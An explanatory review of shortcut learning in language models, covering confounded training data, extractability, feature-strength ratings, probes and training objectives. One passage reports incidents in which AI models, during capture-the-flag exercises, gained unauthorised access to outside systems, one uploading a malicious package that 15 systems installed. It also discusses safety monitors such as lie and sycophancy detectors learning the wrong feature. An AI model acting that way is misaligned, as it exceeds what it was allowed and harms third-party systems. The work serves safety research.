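# Steering language models toward an intended feature when training data contains spurious shortcuts

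## What does it mean for a model to learn a shortcut?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to base their output on a property of the input that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. This property, called the shortcut or spurious feature, merely accompanies the intended feature, which is the property the developer wants the output to depend on. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) treats "spurious" and "shortcut" as near-synonyms, with "spurious" tending to refer to accidents of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" to features that a model picks up easily. Steering a model toward the intended feature means changing the data, the prompt, the training method or the model's internal computations so that its output depends on that feature.

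Suppose a developer wants a classifier that tells computer code from ordinary prose. The developer gathers a thousand passages, gives the label X to those with code and Y to the prose, and trains a language model to produce the labels. Through some accident of collection, all the code comes in Spanish passages and all the prose is in English. "Code or prose" and "Spanish or English" now fit the labels equally well. Two features with two values each make four kinds of passage, and the training set holds only two of them:

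| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| **Code** | training, label X | conflict case |
| **Prose** | conflict case | training, label Y |

Conflict cases are inputs for which the intended feature and the shortcut predict different labels. A classifier that uses the presence of code labels Spanish prose Y and English code X, while one that uses language assigns the opposite labels. Language models fine-tuned on data like these classify by language, so they give a Spanish essay about gardening the same label as a programming tutorial in Spanish.

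### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

The two rules give identical answers on the training passages, so they have the same accuracy and the labels don't favor either. Testing on held-out passages doesn't show which rule a classifier learned, because those passages come from the same two cells. A classifier can score 100% on both the training and held-out passages and then get every conflict case wrong.

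Four rules fit the training set perfectly, since each of the two empty cells can take either label. A classifier may answer X whenever a passage is Spanish, whenever it is code, only when it is both, or whenever it is at least one of the two. We can tell which rule it follows from its answers on the conflict cases.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, used the same design with images in which properties such as colour and shape always varied together. They call the training cells the diagonal, and point out that the diagonal images and their labels form exactly the same dataset whether the labels stand for colours or for shapes. To find out what a network has learned, they label all the cells by one feature and measure accuracy, then repeat this with the other feature. In the Spanish-code case, a classifier that uses only language gets 100% under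 the language labels. Under the code labels it gets 50%, because it is right on the two training cells and wrong on the two conflict cells. However, the method tests only features that somebody has labelled. When Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on faces in which age, gender and ethnicity varied together, they found that none of the three could account for the networks' perfect accuracy on the diagonal, and suspected another, unlabelled cue.

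The general name for this condition is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training pipeline as underspecified if many distinct models can reach equivalent performance on held-out data from the same source. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) shows three such models, which give the same answers on most training and validation images but rely on different visual clues.

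In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B on 200 arithmetic examples in which the first number is always two below the answer and the second is always two above it. "Add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second" therefore both give the right answer on every training example. The two rules give different answers on test pairs such as 17 and 5, where the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model's answers matched the first-number rule on 65.3% of such pairs and the second-number rule on 34.7%.

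Whether 65.3% is a good score depends on which rule Gao and colleagues wanted the model to learn, and the 200 examples don't show which one that was. The same is true of the Spanish code. A team building a language identifier could have collected the same thousand passages, and for that team code would be the shortcut. Which feature is intended depends on the developer's choice, not on the data. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the problem has no solution with diagonal data alone and no knowledge of the deployment task, because whichever feature the model picks, a person could afterwards declare the other one to be the task. According to the textbook, methods that seem to solve it usually rely on an assumption that supplies the missing information. Any way of steering therefore has to bring in the developer's choice from outside the confounded data, perhaps as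 a sentence in a prompt or as a few extra labelled passages.

### Predictivity and log-odds

Predictivity is the probability of the label given the feature. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, adapt the notion from Hermann and colleagues and write it, for a feature value *s* and the label *y*ₛ that goes with it, as

ρ(*s*) = P(*Y* = *y*ₛ | *S* = *s*)

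In the Spanish-code set, P(X | Spanish) and P(X | code) both equal 1, so the confounding is perfect. Now suppose 25 of the 500 code passages are in English and 25 of the 500 prose passages are in Spanish. Code still has a predictivity of 1, but the predictivity of Spanish drops to 475/500, or 0.95. The confounding is now partial, and the 50 unusual passages are counterexamples, which are training examples where the features disagree and the label follows the intended one. With *N* equally common labels, a feature with a predictivity of 1/*N* provides no information about the label.

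Partial confounding creates some training pressure toward the intended feature, but that pressure can be weak. A classifier that uses only language still scores a respectable-looking 95% here, both on the training set and on any test set with the same mixture. Much weaker correlations can also do damage. Gao and colleagues built a medical task with five possible diagnoses and added an early suggestion to some of the case descriptions. The suggestion was right in 70% of those training cases, whereas a random guess would be right in 20%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model diagnosed 65.8% of test cases correctly without a suggestion, but only 37.0% when the same clinical evidence came with a misleading one.

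Accuracy also doesn't show how strongly a model favors one label over another. Log-odds measure this as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities, in units called nats. For a language model that answers with a single letter, the log-odds of X over Y is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two letters.

| Log-odds of X over Y (nats) | Odds | Probability of X |
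|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |

Negative values mirror these, so −3 nats means a 95% probability of Y. The scale is useful because it separates probabilities that are nearly the same. Both 5 nats and 10 nats mean a probability above 99%, but reversing the second takes a much larger push.

To put a number on how firmly a classifier goes by language, take the log-odds of X on Spanish prose and the log-odds of Y on English code, and average them. If the two come to 6 and 4 nats, the classifier follows language over code by 5 nats. Both cells have to go into the average. A classifier with a fixed leaning of 6 nats toward X, whatever the passage, would score +6 on the Spanish prose and −6 on the English code, and the average of zero rightly shows that it follows neither feature. (Feature strength, a number fitted to each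 feature so that the difference between two numbers predicts this average, builds on the same measurement.)

### Probes, fine-tuning and examples in the prompt

A developer can turn a language model into a classifier in several ways, and each can respond differently to the same confounded data. All of them start from a pretrained model, which processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). At every token, each layer computes a long vector of numbers, called its activations.

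A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations while the model stays fixed. It multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares two common ways of finding the weights: logistic regression, which fits a boundary between the two classes, and subtracting one class's average activation from the other's. Running a probe adds little computation, since the model computes the activations anyway.

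Probes also differ in which tokens' activations they use. A mean-pooled probe uses the activations averaged over all tokens of a passage, so a property present throughout the text, such as being in Spanish, can contribute at every token. A decision-token probe uses only the activations at the last token before the model answers. The developer puts the passage into a prompt that ends by asking for X or Y, so by that token the model has processed both the passage and the question.

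Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on new examples, which changes its weights. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. The model receives a passage and the question, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the right letter more probable. Fine-tuning can make the model compute something new about the passage, which a probe cannot do.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a lighter form of fine-tuning. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix *W* that it adapts and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, so that the model uses *W* + γ*AB* in place of *W*, where γ is a scaling constant. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width (the rank) of 16, they hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in *W*. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) puts the trained share at roughly 1% for a model with 7 billion parameters. *A Unified Study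 of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites experiments in which LoRA kept models closer to their pretrained knowledge than full fine-tuning did, but fitted the new data less closely. That difference could matter when the new data are confounded, though it isn't obvious whether it would help or hurt.

In-context learning does not change the model's weights. The developer puts labelled passages into the prompt, followed by an unlabelled one, and the model infers the task from the labelled examples. If every example is either Spanish code or English prose, the prompt is as ambiguous as the training set was.

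### Where the difference matters

Language models pick up accidental correlations from ordinary training data, not only in setups nobody is likely to deploy, such as the code detector built on Spanish programs. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) documents models that rely on correlations between a text's syntax and its subject domain, and shows that an attacker can exploit this to get past a model's refusals. Two further cases have the same structure as the Spanish code example but more serious consequences.

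One example is a detector for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's stated belief instead of answering accurately. Suppose users openly sought validation in every sycophantic conversation the developer could find, and in none of the honest ones. A detector trained on these conversations may learn to detect validation-seeking users instead of sycophancy. It would then miss a model that endorses a false claim from a user who never asked for approval, and it would wrongly flag a frank correction given to a user who wanted praise. The developer's test set contains neither of these conflict cases.

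Bajwa and Poesio guard against a related shortcut, which is treating all agreement as sycophancy. In 29% of their non-sycophantic training examples, the assistant agrees with a user who is right. These replies read exactly like sycophantic ones, so a probe that has learned only to detect agreement misclassifies them. The distinction matters in practice. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement and from sycophantic praise, and warns that a blunt correction can reduce honest agreement along with flattery. However, Bajwa and Poesio's safeguard covers only the shortcut it was built for. The user in their data is always a professor who states a belief and asks for the assistant's view, so how much the user wants approval hardly varies. A good score on this data therefore doesn't show how the probe would treat users who want more or less approval.

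The other case involves a model that takes actions. Suppose a developer trains a model to break into systems when the prompt tells it to, but gives that instruction only in cybersecurity exercises. The intended feature is the instruction, and the shortcut is the appearance of a security challenge. A model that learned the shortcut would start hacking when it came across vulnerable-looking code during an unrelated task, even if nobody had told it to attack.

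In 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must retrieve a secret from a target machine. The prompts said that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. When Anthropic replayed the episode with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model's actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model that had learned to respond to the look of an exercise might well behave like this. The incidents illustrate the harm such a shortcut could cause, but they don't prove that the models had learned one.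 The prompts did set a hacking task, so the instructions and the appearance of an exercise both pointed to hacking, and the incidents can't show which one the models followed. Anthropic describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness, and it found no single root cause when it searched the training data for the origin of the biased reasoning.

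## Which feature does a model learn when the data cannot decide?

When two features fit the labels equally well, which one the model learns depends on the model and the training method. The outcome is far from random, and several research groups have looked for a quantity that predicts it.

### Extractability and evidence

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, began by asking why BERT, an early pretrained language model from Google, followed a flawed shortcut when its activations encoded a better feature. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT accepted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because both contain the same words. Word overlap was an imperfect shortcut even in the training data, where 10% of the examples with overlap had a different label. Simple classifiers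 could recover the better feature, who did what to whom, from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy.

Lovering and colleagues proposed that which feature a model learns depends on two quantities, evidence and extractability. Evidence is the share of training examples in which the shortcut appears without the intended feature and the label follows the intended feature. In the Spanish-code set, these examples would be Spanish prose passages with the label Y. Extractability is how easily a model can learn to detect a feature.

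They measured extractability by minimum description length (MDL). Imagine that a sender and a receiver both hold the same stack of texts, and the sender has to transmit whether each text has the feature. The sender spells out the labels for a small first batch. Both sides train the same classifier on that batch and use its predictions to encode the next, longer batch, which takes few bits if the predictions are good. They go on like this until the receiver has every label. The total number of bits is small for a feature that the classifier learns quickly and accurately. Relative extractability is then

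MDL(shortcut) / MDL(intended feature)

and a value above 1 means that the intended feature is the easier one to learn. Measuring it takes texts from outside the two training cells. To get the shortcut's MDL, for instance, Lovering and colleagues trained a classifier to separate texts with only the shortcut from texts with neither feature. A developer who has nothing but confounded data can't do that.

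Their cleanest test used a small network that classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2, a feature that took about 400 bits to describe. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, which took about 300 bits, the network stopped using the shortcut completely once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted it. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers match, which took almost 400,000 bits, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut.

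Lovering and colleagues found the same pattern in pretrained language models fine-tuned to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Each of 20 datasets paired a rule of grammar with a shortcut. In one of them, the verb has to agree with its subject, but every correct training sentence has a singular noun just before the verb. For each dataset, they raised the evidence from 0% to 50% and recorded the lowest level at which the model got almost everything right. Models needed less evidence when the intended feature was more extractable relative to the shortcut. Spearman's rank correlation between relative extractability and the evidence needed, which compares the two orderings on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. A web summary by Lovering and colleagues instead relates extractability to the models' average test scores. Those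 correlations range from 0.57 for T5 to 0.83 for RoBERTa, except for an older kind of network built on pretrained word vectors, where the correlation is only 0.14.

When the intended feature and the shortcut were perfectly confounded, so that no training example separated them, the models still solved the task properly if the intended feature was easier to extract, but followed the shortcut if it was much harder. BERT and T5 were capable of learning all 20 intended features, and exceeded 99% accuracy on each when they could learn it in isolation. An easy feature can apparently keep a model from learning a harder one that it would otherwise have learned.

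These are correlations, and Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown extractability to be the cause. Some other property of a feature might make it both quick to learn alone and likely to be the one the model uses. Ruling that out would require changing only how easy a feature is to extract.

### Availability

Hermann and colleagues made such changes, though mostly in small networks and image classifiers. They distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input and use it. Their artificial data start from two hidden numbers, one per feature, each of which indicates the correct class with a chosen probability. They multiply each number by a scale factor, spread it over a vector of 100 numbers, and add the two vectors. A larger scale factor makes a feature more available without changing its predictivity.

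Even a statistically optimal classifier would make some use of a partly reliable shortcut, so a network's use of one is weak evidence of bias. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare the network with the optimal classifier for the same data. They define shortcut bias as how much more the network relies on the shortcut than the optimal classifier does, on a scale from −1 to 1.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied on the more available one. They could also rely on a less predictive feature. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and the intended feature was right 90% of the time, the networks were still biased toward the shortcut if its scale factor was 64 times larger. The bias grew as the researchers added layers.

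Availability can depend on simple physical properties such as size. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, an image network relied too much on whichever object covered more pixels. In photographs of birds, where the background was the shortcut, accuracy on birds with misleading backgrounds rose when the researchers enlarged the bird, deleted patches of the background or removed its colour. These experiments altered availability directly, so they are better evidence of causation than the correlations for language models.

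Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for a simplified network with one hidden layer. Write *a*₁ and *a*₂ for the two features' availabilities and μ₁ and μ₂ for two numbers that rise with their predictivities. In a network whose hidden units are ReLUs (units that replace negative values with zero), the direction of the bias is the sign of

(*a*₁²μ₁² − *a*₂²μ₂²)(*a*₁ − *a*₂)

where a plus means a bias toward the more available feature. If the two features are equally predictive, both brackets have the same sign, so the result is always a plus. A large enough gap in predictivity can reverse it. With availabilities of 2 and 1 and values of μ of 1 and 3, the formula gives (4 − 9)(2 − 1) = −5, a bias toward the less available feature.

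The same analysis finds no availability bias in purely linear networks. Linear probes may still show the bias, because they work on activations that a deep nonlinear model has already computed.

Perfectly confounded features are equally predictive by construction, so on this account availability alone should determine which one the model learns. But it is hard to know how available a feature is in ordinary text, where nobody sets a scale factor for features like hedging or dishonesty.

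### One number for each feature

A 2026 study of feature strength approached the problem from the other end. Instead of measuring each feature beforehand, the researchers let features compete in pairs and asked whether a single number for each one could account for all the results. They chose 37 features, each with two opposite values:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Surface | contains code; dense with numbers; many negations |
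| Style and voice | Spanish or English; confident or hedged; formal or casual |
| Structure | questions or statements; story or explanation; argument or neutral description |
| Content and behaviour | lying; harmful advice; sycophancy; refusal; the writer refers to itself as an AI |
| Planted marks | one random string of characters; all capitals; leetspeak (a, e, i, o and s become 4, 3, 1, 0 and 5) |

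The 37 features form 666 pairs, and the researchers could produce all four kinds of passage for 663 of them. Each of these pairs allows two experiments, for a total of 1,326. For example, with Spanish and code, one experiment trains a classifier on Spanish code and English prose, and the other on English code and Spanish prose. The main experiments all used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

The researchers generated a pool of short topics, such as how diet influences mood, and drew both classes from it so that the topic would not predict the label. They adapted the topics where a feature needed it, for example by giving each topic for the medical feature a clinical version and an everyday version, such as reopening a blocked artery and reopening a clogged drain. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a passage on each topic with the required values of both features, and a short program added marks such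 as leetspeak. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every passage and judged each feature separately, using its definition, to check that the passage belonged in its cell. The researchers also matched passage lengths in the conflict cells but not in the training cells.

For every contest they trained classifiers in three ways: full fine-tuning on a prompt that asks for X or Y, a mean-pooled probe that reads only the passage, and a decision-token probe. They scored each classifier by its margin, which is the average log-odds in favor of one feature over the two conflict cells. The two cells usually gave similar answers, with a median gap of 1.3 nats between them. Writing *s*(A) for the strength of feature A, the rule they found is

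margin of A over B ≈ *s*(A) − *s*(B)

Chess ratings work in the same way. Each player has one number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result of a game.

Suppose that language has a strength of 7, density of numbers −1, and lying −6. These strengths are invented for illustration, and so are the measured margins beside them:

| Contest (invented values) | Predicted margin (nats) | Measured margin (nats) |
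|---|---|---|
| Language against numbers | 7 − (−1) = 8 | 7 |
| Numbers against lying | −1 − (−6) = 5 | 4 |
| Language against lying | 7 − (−6) = 13 | 14 |

The rule restricts the results because it requires the last margin to equal the sum of the other two. Here the first two measured margins, 7 and 4, add up to 11, but the third is 14, so no set of strengths can match all three. The researchers fit the strengths by least squares, which minimizes the total squared error and here leaves every prediction off by one nat. Only differences between strengths are meaningful, so adding 100 to all three would change no prediction, and a negative strength doesn't mean that a model avoids the feature.

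In the actual study, 37 strengths have to account for the margins of 663 pairs. The researchers tested this by leaving out one pair at a time, fitting the strengths to all the others and predicting the missing margin:

| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Fit on left-out pairs (1 would be perfect) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Left-out winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

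For fine-tuning, the predicted winner was wrong in 7.6% of pairs, or about 50 of 663. The last row shows that features almost never formed cycles, in which, for example, language beats code, code beats formality and formality beats language. The predictions are somewhat less accurate for very large differences, where the measured margins deviate from a straight line, especially for the probe.

Unrelated properties of the text explain little about which feature the model learns. Predictors based on passage length, topic and paragraph layout scored 0.53, 0.50 and 0.50, where 0.50 is chance. A predictor that only counts words scored about 0.67, which the researchers attribute to pairs whose vocabularies differ, such as Spanish and English or code and prose. The winning features mostly stayed the same when the researchers changed the two label words or let the model answer in free text. In a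 chat format, 91 of 100 pairs kept the same winner.

Features that run through the whole passage, such as leetspeak and language, are among the strongest. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and AI self-reference are among the weakest. This largely holds in a 27-billion-parameter model, although harmful advice competes better there. This ordering is bad for safety monitors, because a developer who trains a lie detector on confounded passages can expect it to learn almost any accompanying feature instead. Validation-seeking by users, from the earlier example of a sycophancy detector, was not among the 37 features, but most of those features would beat sycophancy.

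The definitions account for part of this. A passage counted as lying if it made at least one clearly false claim, whereas writing in Spanish changes nearly every word. But a feature can influence fine-tuning without filling the passage. Planted marks, several of which occur only once in a passage, affected fine-tuned models much more than their small effect on the activations would suggest.

A feature's strength also depends on the training method. The feature rankings from probing and fine-tuning had a rank correlation of only 0.63. The correlation was 0.87 in an earlier round with 21 features, and the researchers attribute the drop to the planted marks and safety features they added later. For probes, strength mostly reflects how far a feature shifts the model's average activations, but this shift predicts strength much less well for fine-tuning. This difference between the methods may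 help explain why extractability predicted fine-tuning as well as it did. Lovering and colleagues measured extractability with classifiers whose weights could all change, so their "probing" was a kind of fine-tuning.

### Where one number is not enough

The rule is least useful for features of similar strength. In these near-ties, about 40% of the fine-tuning seeds (runs that differ only in their random settings) produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same label with high confidence, and so used neither feature. The fitted rule can't be used to detect this failure, because a constant answer gives a margin near zero, as the rule predicts for a near-tie. But the failure is easier to notice than a learned shortcut, because a constant label gives chance-level accuracy even on ordinary test passages.

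When two features were nearly tied, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model followed. A single training run is therefore weak evidence of which feature a model will learn in such cases, and a developer who has checked one fine-tuned classifier on examples where the features conflict would need to check the next one too.

Reversing the correlation between two features can also change which one the model learns, which wouldn't happen if every feature had one fixed strength. The fine-tuned model relied on mood when confident training passages were happy and hedged ones sad, but on confidence when the pairing was reversed. The learned feature also switched for sycophancy against hedging, sycophancy against parenthetical asides, and an argumentative structure against a planted string.

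A developer can't safely assume that a result for one pairing of features holds for the opposite pairing. Suppose tests show that a sycophancy detector ignores hedging when the sycophantic replies are the confident ones. The detector might still follow hedging if the sycophantic replies in the next dataset are the tentative ones. Most pairs gave similar results in both directions, and reversals appeared almost exclusively in fine-tuning. Most reversals involved features that are correlated in the model's activations, but some strongly correlated pairs showed no large effect, and the researchers found no conclusive explanation.

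The study also tested six correlated features at once instead of two. The probe and fine-tuning then agreed less well, by an amount that depended on the layer probed, and the ranking from the pairwise contests did not extend to six features in any simple way. This may be the most important limit in practice. The Spanish-code example has one accidental feature, but real datasets can have a dozen, and the developer may not have identified them all. Lovering and colleagues also studied only one shortcut at a time.

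### Does the training objective change the winner?

Developers often train models on rewards or on comparisons between answers, so a result from training on labels would be of limited use if models learned a different feature under another objective. The feature-strength researchers tested several other objectives on their earlier set of 21 features.

One test trained the model to produce a behaviour instead of a label. The model learned to write cheerfully after one class of passage and gloomily after the other, or to switch between truth and falsehood or between sycophancy and candour. Conflict cases then showed which feature triggered the behaviour. On pairs with clearly different strengths, the dominant feature was always the one the label classifier had followed. Agreement averaged +0.80 on a scale from −1 to +1, meaning that about 90% of individual responses followed that feature. The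 scores were +0.83 for refusing, +0.60 for showing caution and +0.56 for making disclosures. The score for disclosures corresponds to 78% of responses, a weaker but still clear link. A model that learns to hack whenever a task looks like a security exercise would show the same worrying pattern.

They also trained a reward model, which scores answers to help train another model. In its training data, better answers also had a particular style. The reward model learned to rely on the same style features that models had favoured over the alternatives in the labelling experiments.

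Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Here the agreement score was +0.80, against +0.81 for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The mathematics of DPO gives some reason to expect this. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified model whose preference for an answer is a weighted sum of core features, which determine quality, and spurious ones, which don't. With one feature of each kind, the loss for a pair of answers is

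−log σ( β (*w*_core · Δ_core + *w*_spur · Δ_spur) )

where Δ is the difference in a feature between the preferred and the rejected answer, *w* is how far training has moved the feature's weight, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the preferred answer is always one unit more accurate and also one unit longer. Both differences are then 1, and the loss depends only on the sum of the two weights. Weights of 2 for accuracy and 0 for length give exactly the same loss as 0 for accuracy and 2 for length. Comparing answers has removed none of the ambiguity, and what the model learns again depends on which weight training moves more easily.

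The objectives agree on pairs with a clear winner, where agreement is easiest to get, so the agreement may not hold for near-ties. An objective can also affect how well a model learns the task as a whole. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO, which learns from single answers marked as good or bad. In one instruction-following task with a 90% spurious correlation, average accuracy over three Llama models was 32.9% for supervised fine-tuning, 37.1% for DPO and 39.9% for KTO. DPO reached 40.1% when the spurious correlation was 10%. In another task, DPO scored 11.9% at the low level of correlation and 13.3% at the high one, while supervised fine-tuning scored zero at both. These differences are hard to interpret because a method can gain accuracy either by relying less on a shortcut or by learning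 the instructions better.

Reinforcement learning is further from classification, since the model writes its own text and receives only a score for it. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the extractability experiments in this setting. They gave GPT-2 the openings of film reviews and rewarded positive continuations when an intended feature was present and negative continuations when it was absent. In one task, the intended feature was the word "film" instead of "movie", and the shortcut was an "A" at the start. Training prompts began with either "A film review:" or "Movie review:", so the conflict cases were "A movie review:" and "Film review:".

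With fully confounded prompts, the reward on conflict cases rose with the relative extractability of the intended feature. Cruz and colleagues then added prompts with only the shortcut. Four of their six sentiment tasks show how the evidence needed for a high reward on such prompts fell as the intended feature became easier to extract:

| Intended feature | Shortcut | Relative extractability | Evidence needed |
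|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | A dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of 10 | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | An "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| A dash at the start | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | None |

The top and bottom rows use the same two features with the roles swapped. The model learned the dash from confounded data alone when it was the intended feature, but when the dash was the shortcut, half of the training prompts had to contradict it for the model to learn the intended feature.

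A high reward on those prompts didn't always mean that the model had learned the intended rule. Results were mixed on prompts with the intended feature alone, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to treat the three kinds of training prompt as separate cases. When half of the prompts contradicted the dash, the model's reward also fell sharply on prompts with both features. It had probably learned to write negative text every time, much as the classifiers in near-ties settle on one label. The researchers found similar trends in a larger GPT-2 and in a second task about toxic language. But the correlation is based on a few feature pairs, and they discarded runs in which the model didn't earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature.

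Chess-like ratings also appear in work on agents that don't process language. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. For an agent trained on the red cross, "red" and "cross" are perfectly confounded. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, often ones it had never been trained to reach, and recorded which it reached first. A single score per object for each agent predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. These ratings describe how one trained agent chooses among many objects, whereas feature strengths come from comparing many separately trained classifiers, so the two results are similar but don't measure the same thing.

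Brown and Young also found that an agent's training history affects which features it prefers. They trained some agents in two stages with different target objects. After the second stage, the agents still valued features of the first target, even if the second target didn't have them. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and put less value on the second target's new features. Swapping the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably. If language models behave similarly, a feature's strength would depend on what the model has already learned to do, and the strengths found in a fresh Qwen model might not hold after several rounds of training.

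### How reliable are the strengths?

AI systems ran most of the feature-strength experiments, while a person designed them and wrote up the results. That person thinks it more likely than not that at least one of the conclusions is wrong, and gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct. The checks were mainly reading the AI's write-ups to see whether the designs and baselines made sense, running an automated reviewer, and confirming on a sample that the released code reproduced the main numbers, but nobody reviewed the code in detail.

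The biggest worry is that one language model wrote the passages, another judged them, and a person looked at only some of them. If Claude Haiku has a recognisable way of writing falsehoods, for instance, the measured strength of lying partly reflects that mannerism. If it tends to write lies more timidly when it also has to sound cheerful, the two features are no longer independent, and the contest between them doesn't quite match its label. The second model would miss both problems because it only checks whether each passage fits the definitions. Training a larger model on the same passages, as the researchers did with the safety features, would not uncover them either.

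The broad claim that a model follows the feature it can most easily use has stronger support. Lovering and colleagues, Hermann and colleagues, and Cruz and colleagues all reached it using data from simple templates or formulas, which cannot contain such mannerisms. But none tested lying or sycophancy, so the evidence for the low rank of those two features comes from passages that Claude Haiku wrote.

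## Why do linear probes follow the shortcut?

A linear probe only weights activations that the model has already computed, so which of two confounded features it follows depends on how far each one shifts those activations. For the simplest kind of probe, a short calculation shows which feature that is.

### The larger activation difference wins

The activation difference of a feature is the model's average activation on texts with the feature minus its average on texts without it. Call the difference between Spanish and English **a**, and the difference between code and prose **b**. Suppose that the two effects simply add up, so that Spanish shifts the activations equally in code and in prose. Measured from the centre of the four cells, the average activations are then

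| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| **Code** | (**a** + **b**)/2 | (−**a** + **b**)/2 |
| **Prose** | (**a** − **b**)/2 | (−**a** − **b**)/2 |

Training uses only Spanish code, with label X, and English prose, with label Y. A probe that subtracts one class average from the other gets the weights

(**a** + **b**)/2 − (−**a** − **b**)/2 = **a** + **b**

and its threshold, halfway between the two averages, is zero. For Spanish prose, a conflict case, the weighted sum of the activations is

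(**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**)/2 = (|**a**|² − **a**·**b** + **b**·**a** − |**b**|²)/2 = (|**a**|² − |**b**|²)/2

Here |**a**| is the length of **a**. The two middle terms cancel, however much the features overlap. If **a** is longer than **b**, the score for Spanish prose is positive and the probe labels it X. English code lies at the opposite point, so its score is the negative of that and the probe labels it Y. The probe therefore labels both by language. If **b** is longer, it labels both by whether they are code.

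For example, let **a** = (3, 0) and **b** = (1, 2). The squared lengths are 9 and 5, so language should outweigh code, with a score of (9 − 5)/2 = 2. The weights are (4, 2) and Spanish prose lies at (1, −1), which gives the same score, 4 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 2. The weights include the code direction in full, so the probe has in a sense learned the intended feature as well, but language outweighs code because code shifts the activations less.

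The score is the difference between two numbers, one for each feature, so the chess-style rule from the feature-strength study follows from the geometry for this kind of probe. A feature's strength is proportional to the squared length of its activation difference.

Reversing the correlation doesn't help. If the training set holds Spanish prose with label X and English code with label Y, the weights become **a** − **b** = (2, −2). Spanish code is now a conflict case at (2, 1), and its score is 2 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 2, so the probe again follows language, by the same margin. The measurements are consistent with this, since almost all the pairs in which a reversal changed the learned feature came from fine-tuning.

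Training on all four cells in equal numbers does help. If the labels follow language, the X passages average **a**/2 and the Y passages average −**a**/2, so the weights are **a** alone. If the labels follow code, the weights are **b** alone. In the example, these are (1, 2), which correctly score Spanish prose at −1 and English code at +1.

A probe this simple can fail even on balanced data, because the two directions may overlap. With **b** = (1, 1) instead of (1, 2), Spanish prose lies at (1, −0.5) and scores +0.5, so the probe misclassifies it as code. A probe that used only the second coordinate would classify all four cells correctly, but subtracting averages doesn't produce that probe. Logistic regression can produce it if the weights aren't too tightly constrained.

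### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes a probe that subtracts one class average from the other. Logistic regression behaves almost the same way when it is strongly regularised, meaning that training heavily penalises large weights. The penalty keeps the weights near zero, where the logistic loss is almost a straight line, so the best weights are proportional to the difference between the class averages. The feature-strength study used probes of this kind.

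A lighter penalty changes the weights but doesn't remove the bias toward the shortcut. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, logistic regression approaches the max-margin classifier as the penalty shrinks to zero. This classifier has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Suppose the intended feature moves one coordinate to +1 or −1 and the shortcut moves another to +3 or −3. The smallest weights that give the training example (1, 3) a score of 1 are (0.1, 0.3), and 0.9 of that score comes from the shortcut. The conflict case (1, −3) gets a score of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the probe follows the shortcut.

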